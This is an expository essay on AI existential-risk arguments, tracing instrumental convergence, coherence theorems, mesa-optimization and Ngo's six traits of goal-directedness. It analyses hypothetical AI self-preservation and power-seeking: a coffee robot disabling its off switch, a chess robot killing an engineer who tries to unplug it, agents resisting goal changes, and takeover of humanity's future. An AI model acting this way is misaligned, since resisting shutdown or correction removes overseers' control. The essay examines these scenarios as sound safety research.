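# How arguments for AI existential risk since 2020 have weakened their assumptions about agency

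## The original argument and what it assumed about agents

Arguments for AI existential risk are arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Some concern people misusing AI. The best-known one concerns AI systems that turn against human interests without anyone intending it, because they pursue their own goals and human control gets in the way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out its core in the conference paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a chess-playing robot as the example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell restated it in *Human Compatible* (2019).

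The examples in the original argument feature an agent with one fixed goal, which it promotes as well as it can. Since 2020, the main restatements have started from weaker assumptions about agency. People still disagree about how much of the original conclusion follows from these weaker assumptions.

### The argument in steps

Assembled from the three authors, the classical argument runs like this:

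1. People will build an AI system that is far better than humans at finding means to ends, and that has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake.
2. That final goal will differ from what humans want.
3. Power helps with almost any final goal. "Power" here covers survival, resources and freedom from interference.
4. A highly capable agent does what helps its final goal, so the system will seek power.
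5. Its capabilities are great enough for it to succeed, against human resistance if need be.
6. Therefore humans will permanently lose control of their future.

The usual support for the second premise is what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might, for example, value nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish the second premise, which is about what will happen. Bostrom partly closes this gap by remarking that a goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build than a goal like human welfare. Russell closes more of it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), where he argues that people cannot write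 down what they want completely and correctly, so a machine that pursues a written-down objective will sooner or later pursue the wrong one. His standard illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The third premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom held that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue certain means because they are "useful intermediaries to the achievement of almost any final goal". He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. The qualifier "almost any" is needed because a system whose goal is to do nothing has little use for resources such as money.

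### Expected utility and the coffee robot

Decision theorists have an exact account of what it is to promote a goal as well as possible. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the numbers of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always picks the action for which this sum is highest.

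Suppose a robot's job is to fetch coffee, and its utility is 100 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. It can set off at once, with a 5% chance of failure, mostly because somebody may switch it off on the way. Or it can first disable its off switch, which cuts the chance of failure to 1%.

- Set off at once: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95
- Disable the switch first: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99

A maximizer disables its off switch even though survival appears nowhere in its utility function. Russell illustrated this in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* with a robot that fetches coffee. Death is not bad for the robot in itself, but a dead robot cannot fetch coffee. He was answering a common objection. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had said that AI systems would have no urge to preserve themselves unless people built one in. Russell replied that the urge arises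 as a subgoal of whatever goal people do build in.

He later gave the point a more mathematical form in an exchange with LeCun and others, collected as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his simple model, an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Mathematically, the agent's best strategy includes pressing the button, provided that doing so carries no penalty. The model doesn't establish whether real AI systems will resemble this agent.

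### Where the maximizer does the work

Small changes to the coffee robot are enough to make it leave the switch alone, and they show what the argument took for granted.

Suppose first that the robot also values having a working off switch, and that losing the switch subtracts 10 points. Disabling the switch is now worth 99 − 10 = 89, less than the 95 for setting off at once. Russell's examples exclude such a second concern by stipulation. In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, the robot's "sole directive" is to fetch coffee. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, similarly supposed a chess robot whose utility function contains only chess. It ends up killing the engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, since its function includes no penalty for murder.

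Real agents usually care about several things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender of the classical argument can reply that a maximizer can have any number of concerns as long as a single function trades them off, so a second concern protects people only if it is given enough weight. If coffee is worth 1,000 points and the switch still only 10, disabling the switch again scores higher, by 980 to 950.

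The next assumption is that there is no limit on how much the agent wants. A robot that accepts any plan worth at least 90, by contrast, has no reason to prefer 99 to 95. Bostrom showed in a footnote that a modest goal can fail to provide the same safety if the agent still maximizes expected utility. An agent that maximizes the expected utility of making exactly 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

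The original argument also assumes, less explicitly, that agents are consistent over time. An agent has a reason to disable its off switch only if it cares at that moment about what happens later. Bostrom therefore limited his case for self-preservation to agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. He added that such an agent has a reason to protect the goal itself, since it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Without this assumption, agents can still seek some power, but it is harder to explain why humans would lose control permanently. A system that starts afresh with every task, or whose goals drift, has less reason to hold on to power it gained earlier.

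Finally, the robot judges every action only by its outcome. It compares 95 with 99 and ignores the kind of act involved in getting there. People often reason differently. Someone who has promised not to touch the switch may refuse to touch it whatever the odds of getting coffee. A robot that followed such a rule would reject disabling the switch without comparing the scores. Unlike the 10-point penalty above, the rule would still hold if the coffee were worth more.

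The three authors committed to this picture to different degrees. Omohundro accepted it outright. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that self-improving systems would remove their own irrationalities until they behaved as maximizers, since others could exploit them otherwise. The mathematical results behind that claim are called coherence theorems. Bostrom committed to less. He stated his two theses in terms of goals and reasons, without mentioning a utility function, and he denied that an agent has any strong general reason to remove every incoherence in its beliefs. He brings in a maximizer when he needs acquisition to have no stopping point, as in the paperclip example. The argument seems to rely on maximization most in its fourth premise, and Thorstad notes that existing arguments for that step often assume something like expected utility maximization.

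Showing that a machine maximizes an objective is not enough to establish the conclusion either. Russell himself proposes a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are. When a person reaches for the off switch, such a machine has evidence that it was about to do something the person doesn't want, so letting the person switch it off scores higher than resisting. Russell sees the danger in what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. The argument therefore needs its second premise, that the machine's goals conflict with ours, whatever one thinks of the other premises.

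### Weaker premises and weaker conclusions

One premise is weaker than another if everything that meets the stronger premise also meets the weaker one, but not the reverse. For example, "the system makes plans to reach its goals" is weaker than "the system is an expected utility maximizer that makes plans to reach its goals". A weaker premise is at least as likely to be true, and usually more likely, but the conclusion may no longer follow from it. If the coffee robot is an expected utility maximizer, one can deduce from the two sums above that it will disable the switch, but if one knows only that it makes plans, one can deduce only that it might.

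Some made-up probabilities show what an argument can gain from a weaker premise. Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI systems will be maximizers with misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the people who build or use them want, and that disempowerment is certain if they are. Suppose also that the weaker premise, that they will be systems that plan and have misaligned goals, has a probability of 80%. The 80% includes the original 20%, so the total risk cannot be lower than before. Any increase must come from the other 60%, the cases where the systems plan but do not maximize. If a third of those also end in disempowerment, the total risk rises to 40%. If none do, it stays at 20%, and the new premise is much more believable but adds nothing to the case for the conclusion. The author can then add a premise that links planning with misaligned goals to disempowerment,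 or settle for a lesser conclusion.

An argument for AI risk can settle for one of several weaker conclusions. The weakest is that AI systems will sometimes seek power, meaning that they will act to gain or keep control that would help with a wide range of goals. A single robot that disables its off switch once and is caught would make this true. A stronger conclusion is that power-seeking will cause large-scale harm, such as many deaths or the collapse of institutions, from which humanity could still recover. A still stronger one is disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose control over their future. Some writers also claim that disempowerment is nearly certain, which is much harder to defend even though the outcome is no worse.

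Thorstad also distinguishes three claims within the instrumental convergence thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that power would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the further claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, for example, but few rob banks for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the classical conclusion depends on. Whether the attempt would succeed is a separate question, addressed by the fifth premise.

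Bostrom's own claims have fallen at different points on the scale. In 2012 he wrote of potential dangers and granted that agents with equally powerful rivals might not find expansion worthwhile. Two years later he made a stronger claim, which J. Dmitri Gallow quotes as "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". This is close to the top of the scale, although "default" leaves room for people to prevent the catastrophe. More recent surveys of the debate describe a more modest aim. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, advise readers to treat the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof or very high probability.

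### How present systems come to behave as they do

The chess robot and the coffee robot have objectives that were written down in advance. Developers instead train present AI systems, and the later versions of the argument depend on how training works. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers step by step until it performs well. Machine learning researchers call the trained system a policy when they treat it as a rule that maps what it observes to what it does.

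Training a language model such as ChatGPT begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can fail to capture what the designers wanted. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but was rewarded for in-game points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from people's judgments of the system's answers, often through a second model trained to predict those judgments.

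A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to carry out an assigned task over many steps. An early example, Auto-GPT, connected ChatGPT to the internet so that it could work towards a goal the user typed in.

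## Why the utility-maximizer assumption lost support

Developers do not write a utility function into a neural network, so anyone who expects trained AI systems to be expected utility maximizers has to explain how they would become maximizers. For years the usual explanation was the coherence argument. Omohundro brought it into the debate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, gave the best-known version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The argument does not depend on how the system was built. It claims that an agent that is not a maximizer can lose things it values and get nothing in return, and that a very capable agent will not let this continue.

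### The money pump

The argument draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. The theorem shows that the preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if one can give every outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

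- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B, provided the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
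- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent will satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are supposed to supply one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one cent for the swap. It starts with A and ten dollars. A trader offers to swap its A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a cent each time. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it will get. After one round it has A and $9.97, and after a hundred it has A and $7.00.

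Reversing any one of the three preferences would stop the losses. If the agent came to prefer A to C, it would refuse the trader's first offer, and the numbers 3, 2 and 1 could represent its ranking of A, B and C. The coherence argument generalizes from this case by assuming that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to similar losses, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will have eliminated all such weaknesses.

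### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people should not expect to spot inconsistencies in an agent much smarter than they are, since the agent could have spotted them too. But he argued that this is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

Take the agent that has just lost three cents in one round of trading, and call the complete history of what happened $h^*$. Now define a utility function over histories:

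$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This function assigns 1 to accepting all three trades and 0 to keeping the money, so the agent exploited by the money pump maximizes it perfectly. A similar function can be constructed for any agent. Shah's version assigns 1 to each action the agent would take after a given history and 0 to any other action, so it also covers situations that never arise.

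One has to know an agent's behaviour before writing a utility function that fits it, so knowing only that the agent maximizes some utility function gives no reason to expect one behaviour rather than another. If the coffee robot disables its off switch tomorrow, a function that gives 1 to disabling the switch will fit. If it leaves the switch alone, a different function will fit equally well. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. Both maximize a function of this kind, and neither has any use for money or power.

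Shah answered the objection that such agents are too stupid to worry about by arguing that an agent could in principle contain an excellent model of the world and not use it to choose its actions. He agreed that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about what people build, and the coherence argument was supposed to work from intelligence alone. Shah also made an exception, which became important later, for systems that maximize a utility function explicitly represented inside them. He would expect such a system to pursue goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple to be represented there.

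The natural fix is to restrict what a utility function can be about. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, considered the most obvious restriction, that utility must attach to states of the world at a single moment. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only momentary states count, the traveller has spent $150 to end up where they began, but if utility can depend on whole courses of events, they may simply like round trips.

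No theorem requires an agent to care only about momentary states, and many ordinary goals concern more than that. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No single snapshot of the world could show whether that happened. People who value keeping their promises also care about how a situation came about.

The restricted version also has a loophole, since the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. They are a little older and they remember the trip. Calling them inconsistent requires deciding that these differences don't matter, and the axioms provide no basis for that decision. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in his definitions but stood by the general argument. He recommended using the looser idea of goal-directedness to predict behaviour instead of formal coherence, and in 2020 he divided goal-directedness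 into six traits.

### What the theorems leave out

Shah and Ngo questioned the relevance of the mathematics but did not dispute it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the mathematical premise. The coherence argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better for the agent in some respect and worse in none. Thornley reviewed the theorems that people had cited and concluded that none of them is the theorem the argument needs.

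| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | One can represent an agent as a maximizer if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | Any link between violating the axioms and losing something |
| Dutch book results | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
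| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any mention of losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that is not dominated maximizes expected utility under some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The argument's crucial weakness is its assumption that preferences are complete, meaning that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. This is a substantive assumption, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. In Thornley's examples, someone offered two pots of ten dollars each will be indifferent, but will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might well not change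 that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

A money pump can exploit agents with such gaps. Suppose the agent owns the egg and a dollar. A trader offers it the album for both, and it may accept, since it has no preference either way. The trader then offers it the egg alone for the album, and it may accept again for the same reason. It now has the egg without the dollar, which is worse than what it started with.

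Thornley's agent escapes the money pump by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When it took the album, it turned down the egg with the dollar. The egg alone is worse than that, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this rule protects against every money pump used to argue for completeness and never requires the agent to act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can work out what it would do at later steps.

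An agent with cyclic preferences would sometimes have to act against its preferences to follow the rule. After trading A for C, it would have to refuse B because it likes B less than A, even though it prefers B to C. So the original money pump is still an argument against cyclic preferences. In the discussion under Thornley's post, Shah proved that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no such cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. They ended up agreeing on the mathematics and disagreeing only about whether earlier authors had made an error or left an assumption unstated. Either way, anyone who wants to conclude that an agent will maximize expected utility has to argue for completeness.

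The other axioms are also open to doubt. Thornley points out that the most careful money-pump arguments for them, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. Violating continuity doesn't even lead to a sure loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of a terrible outcome, which may be unwise but does lower the agent's risk.

Even if every axiom had a good money pump behind it, capable systems might still have exploitable preferences. On a company board with three directors, one might rank three options in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. By majority vote, the board would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the same preferences as the agent that lost its money. Companies are under heavy pressure to make good decisions, and many boards still decide by majority vote.

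Inconsistent preferences seldom do an agent much harm, because exploiting them takes someone who knows the preferences, wants to take advantage of them and can offer the right series of trades. Swindlers mostly lie instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against lies. Perfect consistency can also require more computation than any system has, since the system must find the choice with the highest expected utility across a detailed set of possibilities. Developers could use the same effort to make the system better informed. It seems reasonable to expect advanced AI systems to get rid of inconsistencies that do them serious harm, but less reasonable to expect them to get rid of all inconsistencies.

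### Coherence as a pressure

The best reply to Shah is *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), by the researcher Katja Grace. She accepts that any behaviour is consistent with maximizing some utility function, so coherence can't rule any behaviour out. But she argues that it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others. She adds that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an onlooker can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour.

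One of her examples is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then accepts an upgrade to $7 because it includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, and the extra dollar buys only classes they cannot attend. Somebody could describe a utility function that ranks this sequence of purchases above every other. But if the program has some preference for its user keeping their money, both it and its developers have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

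Grace thinks agents can be pushed to become more coherent by their own self-correction, by designers and training that favour consistent versions, and by competition. She guesses that an agent that is indifferent about buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on a price of twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will then waste less and so pursue its existing aims more effectively. She concludes that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed, and that this points at least weakly towards risk.

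She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still violate expected utility theory in well-known experiments, so hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make us coherent. By her own account, the coherence arguments also do not obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Other defenders start with an agent whose goal is clear. *Coherence arguments lead to utility theory*, an undated blog post, describes a hospital administrator with a budget of $1,000,000 who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If she spends $500,000 on something that saves one life and turns down something at the same price that would save three, she could save two more people at no extra cost by switching. If she makes every such improvement, she will behave roughly as though saving a life had a single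 price. In *On expected utility, part 4* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a very general argument of this type for making consistent trade-offs, both between goods and between ways the world might turn out. His own case for AI risk avoids assuming utility maximization.

Her utility function also differs from the ones in Shah's construction. "Lives saved" is a short description that helps predict what she will do with next year's budget, whereas the twitching robot's function is just a record of its twitches. This may be why, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a defender of the essay called it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour can be rationalized as maximization. The defender granted that it probably isn't useful to model plenty of useful tools as maximizers.

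I think most of the participants could still accept that if a system already cares about outcomes, and if waste hurts it or its makers, it will probably become more consistent about the things it trades off often. That doesn't explain why it would care about outcomes. The administrator is consistent because the example gives her a goal and a budget. In his exchange with Thornley, Shah wrote that one also has to argue that AI will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this that don't rely on coherence. Consistency also doesn't determine how far the agent would go in pursuing a goal, which depends on what else it cares about.

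### AI services and learned optimizers

If a highly capable system doesn't necessarily have goals, an argument for AI risk has to consider which systems people will build and how those systems work internally. Two publications from 2019 raised these questions, and later versions of the argument had to address them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent, a model that began as an idealization of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is perform tasks, or in his terms provide services, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Ngo notes that these services are bounded in the time they take and the resources they use.

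Together, such services could be very powerful. Drexler (2019) points out in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop that January, that research and development is itself a collection of tasks. People can automate these tasks one by one, and the automated research then helps produce further services, including better research tools. On this view, the ability to develop new services on demand is general intelligence, and no single system needs a lasting goal of its own.

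Such bounds leave a system with less reason to hold on to power, but a robot built to provide a coffee-fetching service could still disable its off switch while doing so. Drexler also allowed that people might build agents. A passage quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, an overview of his framework, describes them as "a class of service-providing products" that progress does not depend on. Language-model agents fit that description, and their existence shows that people will build agents even if progress doesn't require them. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought his abstract model fit the new situation fairly well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. After his report, people could no longer just assume that advanced AI would take the form of an agent and had to give reasons, such as the usefulness of agents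 or the way training works.

The other publication, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), addressed what goes on inside a trained network. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer was an optimizer, having searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

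Defining an optimizer by its internal search avoids the triviality problem. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a bottle cap arguably has a "behavioral objective", meaning an objective that its behaviour appears to optimize, but that objective is merely to behave like a bottle cap. Shah's construction gives the twitching robot the same kind of objective, but the robot is an optimizer only if it searches for its twitches. The coffee robot is an optimizer if it calculates a value of 95 for one plan and 99 for another.

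An optimizer in this sense need not maximize expected utility. It might search through only a handful of plans, or settle for the first one that scores well. A system could also satisfy the axioms without being an optimizer, since a network could have learned habits that happen to produce consistent choices. So neither condition is logically weaker than the other. The new definition gave the argument something that researchers could look for in a network and that training might plausibly produce.

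Hubinger and colleagues consider the possibility that training, which is itself a search, produces a network that runs its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its search uses whatever objective led to good performance in training, which can differ from the objective the developers used. In their toy example, developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things score equally well. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the second agent will competently navigate to a red object instead of the door.

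"Risks from Learned Optimization" does not show that advanced systems will be optimizers, and it calls the conditions under which training produces them "very poorly understood". It also assumes that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, though it says in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. If search isn't necessary, a dangerous system might not meet the paper's definition of an optimizer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later described wanting purely in terms of behaviour.

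## Goal-directedness as a set of separate traits

By 2020, anyone arguing for AI risk needed a description of goal-directed systems that was narrower than utility maximization, which fits any behaviour, and that did not depend on finding an explicit objective inside a network. Ngo proposed one in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He was dissatisfied with existing arguments because the early ones fitted modern machine learning poorly and the later ones were short and scattered.

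He calls his version the second species argument. Humans control the world more than any other species does because of their intelligence, and they may lose that control if they build something more intelligent. The argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue long-term, large-scale goals.
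3. By default, those goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. The development of such systems would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, given the ones before it. He is most confident in the first and least confident in the second, the premise about agency. The classical argument assumes that the system has a final goal and does whatever helps achieve it. Ngo treats this as a separate claim that needs evidence.

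The assumption that an AI will have large-scale goals needs evidence, because power is useful only to an agent whose goals are large enough to benefit from it, and dangerous only if the agent will pursue it to extremes. Human history supports this assumption less than it seems to. Ngo points out that humans took over the world without anybody planning centuries ahead, through many individuals each extending their own influence a little, for instance by inventing a slightly better tool. Evolution also gave humans a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from working out that power is useful.

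### What a system is for and what it wants

Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what its designers or evolution selected it to do well, from the system's own goals. Insects maintain complex societies without knowing what a society is. Ngo thinks the same was probably true of the AI systems that had learned to play the video games StarCraft and Dota at a high level, which may not have understood what winning was or how their moves led to it. A system could even have the design objective of accumulating power without wanting power. His example is a program that trades shares very well but does not understand how its trades affect society.

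Ngo considered and rejected three existing accounts of when a system has a goal of its own. One was expected utility maximization, which he rejected for much the same reason as Shah did.

Another was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. This works well for a chess program, whose moves people can often predict by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen. Ngo objects that the stance works only if people already know which goals are likely. They know what chess programs are for, but they don't know what goals a neural network with a trillion parameters has learned. They would have to guess from their experience of human goals, and they are still trying to find out whether that experience applies to AI. A commenter on the report replied that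 goals have a simple structure, so there aren't that many candidates to try.

Utility theory and the intentional stance also work poorly for systems that pursue a goal badly. A beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win, but someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the beginner wanted to lose. Correcting that mistake requires knowing how the beginner chooses moves. Ngo therefore wanted a definition that refers to a system's thinking as well as its behaviour.

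Ngo called the definition of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues a promising start on defining goal-directedness. But it requires an explicitly represented objective, and he asked what, if anything, is explicitly represented in a human brain. The definition also puts human planners in the same class as gradient descent, which searches for better settings for a neural network by making small adjustments but doesn't plan.

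### Six traits that come in degrees

Ngo's alternative is a list of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. He offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition.

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An advanced physics model might lack this, because it could describe everything in detail except itself and its own outputs.
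- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system would score low if the only plans it considered were ways of dividing a question into parts and answering them in order.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. Humans do this only in part, since they also follow rules about what they may do and how they may reason.
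- Scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice. An agent that cares only about small, local events may ignore the long-term effects of what it does.
- Coherence: the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best. People lack coherence when they are torn between two desires or when their goals keep changing, and a group lacks it when its members want different things.
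- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change. An agent that carries out plans made by several other AI systems might be unable to rethink a plan that had stopped working.

Small changes to the coffee robot show what the traits do. If the robot's model of the world leaves out the robot itself, it cannot work out that being switched off would stop it from getting the coffee. If it only considers plans that are different routes to the café, it never considers disabling the switch. The robot with a rule against touching the switch scores low on consequentialism. A robot without coherence might decide to disable the switch but could change its mind halfway, and one without flexibility could give up when it finds a cover over the switch.

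Scale is harder to define. In the discussion under his report, Ngo describes someone who could order ten coffees instead of one to make it 1% more likely that at least one arrives. Most people wouldn't, partly to save money but also because they think of their goal as getting a coffee, not as maximizing the probability of getting one. Bostrom's paperclip maker, with its endless checks, tries to maximize the probability of meeting its goal. Ngo was unsure whether AI systems would do the same, and he conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad word for a property that depends partly on how an agent thinks about its goal.

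He also scores a few familiar systems. The table follows his remarks where he makes them and elsewhere applies his definitions roughly.

| Trait | Calculator | Route-finder | Question-answering system | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | Little or none | Possibly none | High |
| Planning | None | Slight: compares routes | Low if it can only divide up questions | High, but not always used |
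| Consequentialism | None | Limited: reroutes drivers around traffic | Low if it just gives the likeliest answer | Partial: rules and habits matter too |
| Scale | None | Low: one journey | Low: one question | Varies: some people care about future centuries |
| Coherence | None | Slight | Depends on the design | Partial: conflicts and changes of mind |
| Flexibility | None | Slight: replans after a wrong turn | Depends on the design | High |

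Ngo says that a system counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the traits, without needing a perfect score on any of them. Systems can therefore be partial agents in many ways. A system could be excellent at planning but have no goals beyond the next hour, or have goals for the distant future but be too disorganized to pursue them effectively.

Ngo's condition is not strictly weaker than expected utility maximization. Shah's twitching robot maximizes a utility function but needs none of the six traits, and an agent could score highly on all six and still have some inconsistent preferences. Ngo gives up the mathematical definition, so he can't deduce exactly what an agent will do, but he gains conditions that have some bearing on whether a system will seek power.

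A commenter on Ngo's report suspected that the first three traits together amount to a description of an optimizer, since a system that ranks plans by their outcomes needs some objective to rank them with. Ngo answered that his definition requires only that the system represent the values of its choices, and admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. The list still seems to have part of the problem he found in Hubinger and colleagues' work, because anyone measuring consequentialism in a neural network would have to find out what the network uses to compare plans.

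Even an AI that scores high on every trait may not be dangerous, because the danger also depends on its goals. Ngo says that a highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never try to gain influence. Conversely, an AI that valued power for its own sake might seek it even if it had few of the traits. The argument therefore still depends heavily on the third premise, about misaligned goals.

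### Whether training selects for agency

Ngo treats agency as a set of capabilities that a system has to develop during training. He argues that a system won't become agentic just because it is intelligent, without selection for agency. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer but have none of the six traits. He compares such models to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

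Ngo also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills humans find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Goals and desires come easily to humans, but scientific research is hard. If the paradox holds here, it may be easier to build an AI that does research than one that has goals and desires. Ngo suggests that understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us because our ancestors survived by doing both.

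But he gives several reasons to expect the opposite. Humans developed general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended environment, and developers might have to train AI in a similar way. In such an environment, training will favour systems that think about the long-term effects of their actions, because they will generally do better. Competition between systems adds to this pressure, because each has to revise its plans in response to its opponents' moves. Ngo notes, though, that interaction among humans also produced altruism. If several training methods work, economic pressure will favour whichever produces the most agentic systems, since they will be the most useful. For example, a question-answering system that has the goal of helping its users understand the world might be worth more than one that only gives accurate answers. Finally, a system that can modify itself has a reason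 to make itself more agentic, because that would help it achieve its goals.

Agency may well require selection, as Ngo says, but developers may select for it. This is roughly what happened to language models after he wrote. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network trained only to model human text has no goals, but that developers typically give it some through later training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. It adds that leading companies are now focused on building general-purpose agents. Language models are therefore some evidence that a system can be intelligent without being an agent, and also that companies will turn such systems into agents when agents are more useful.

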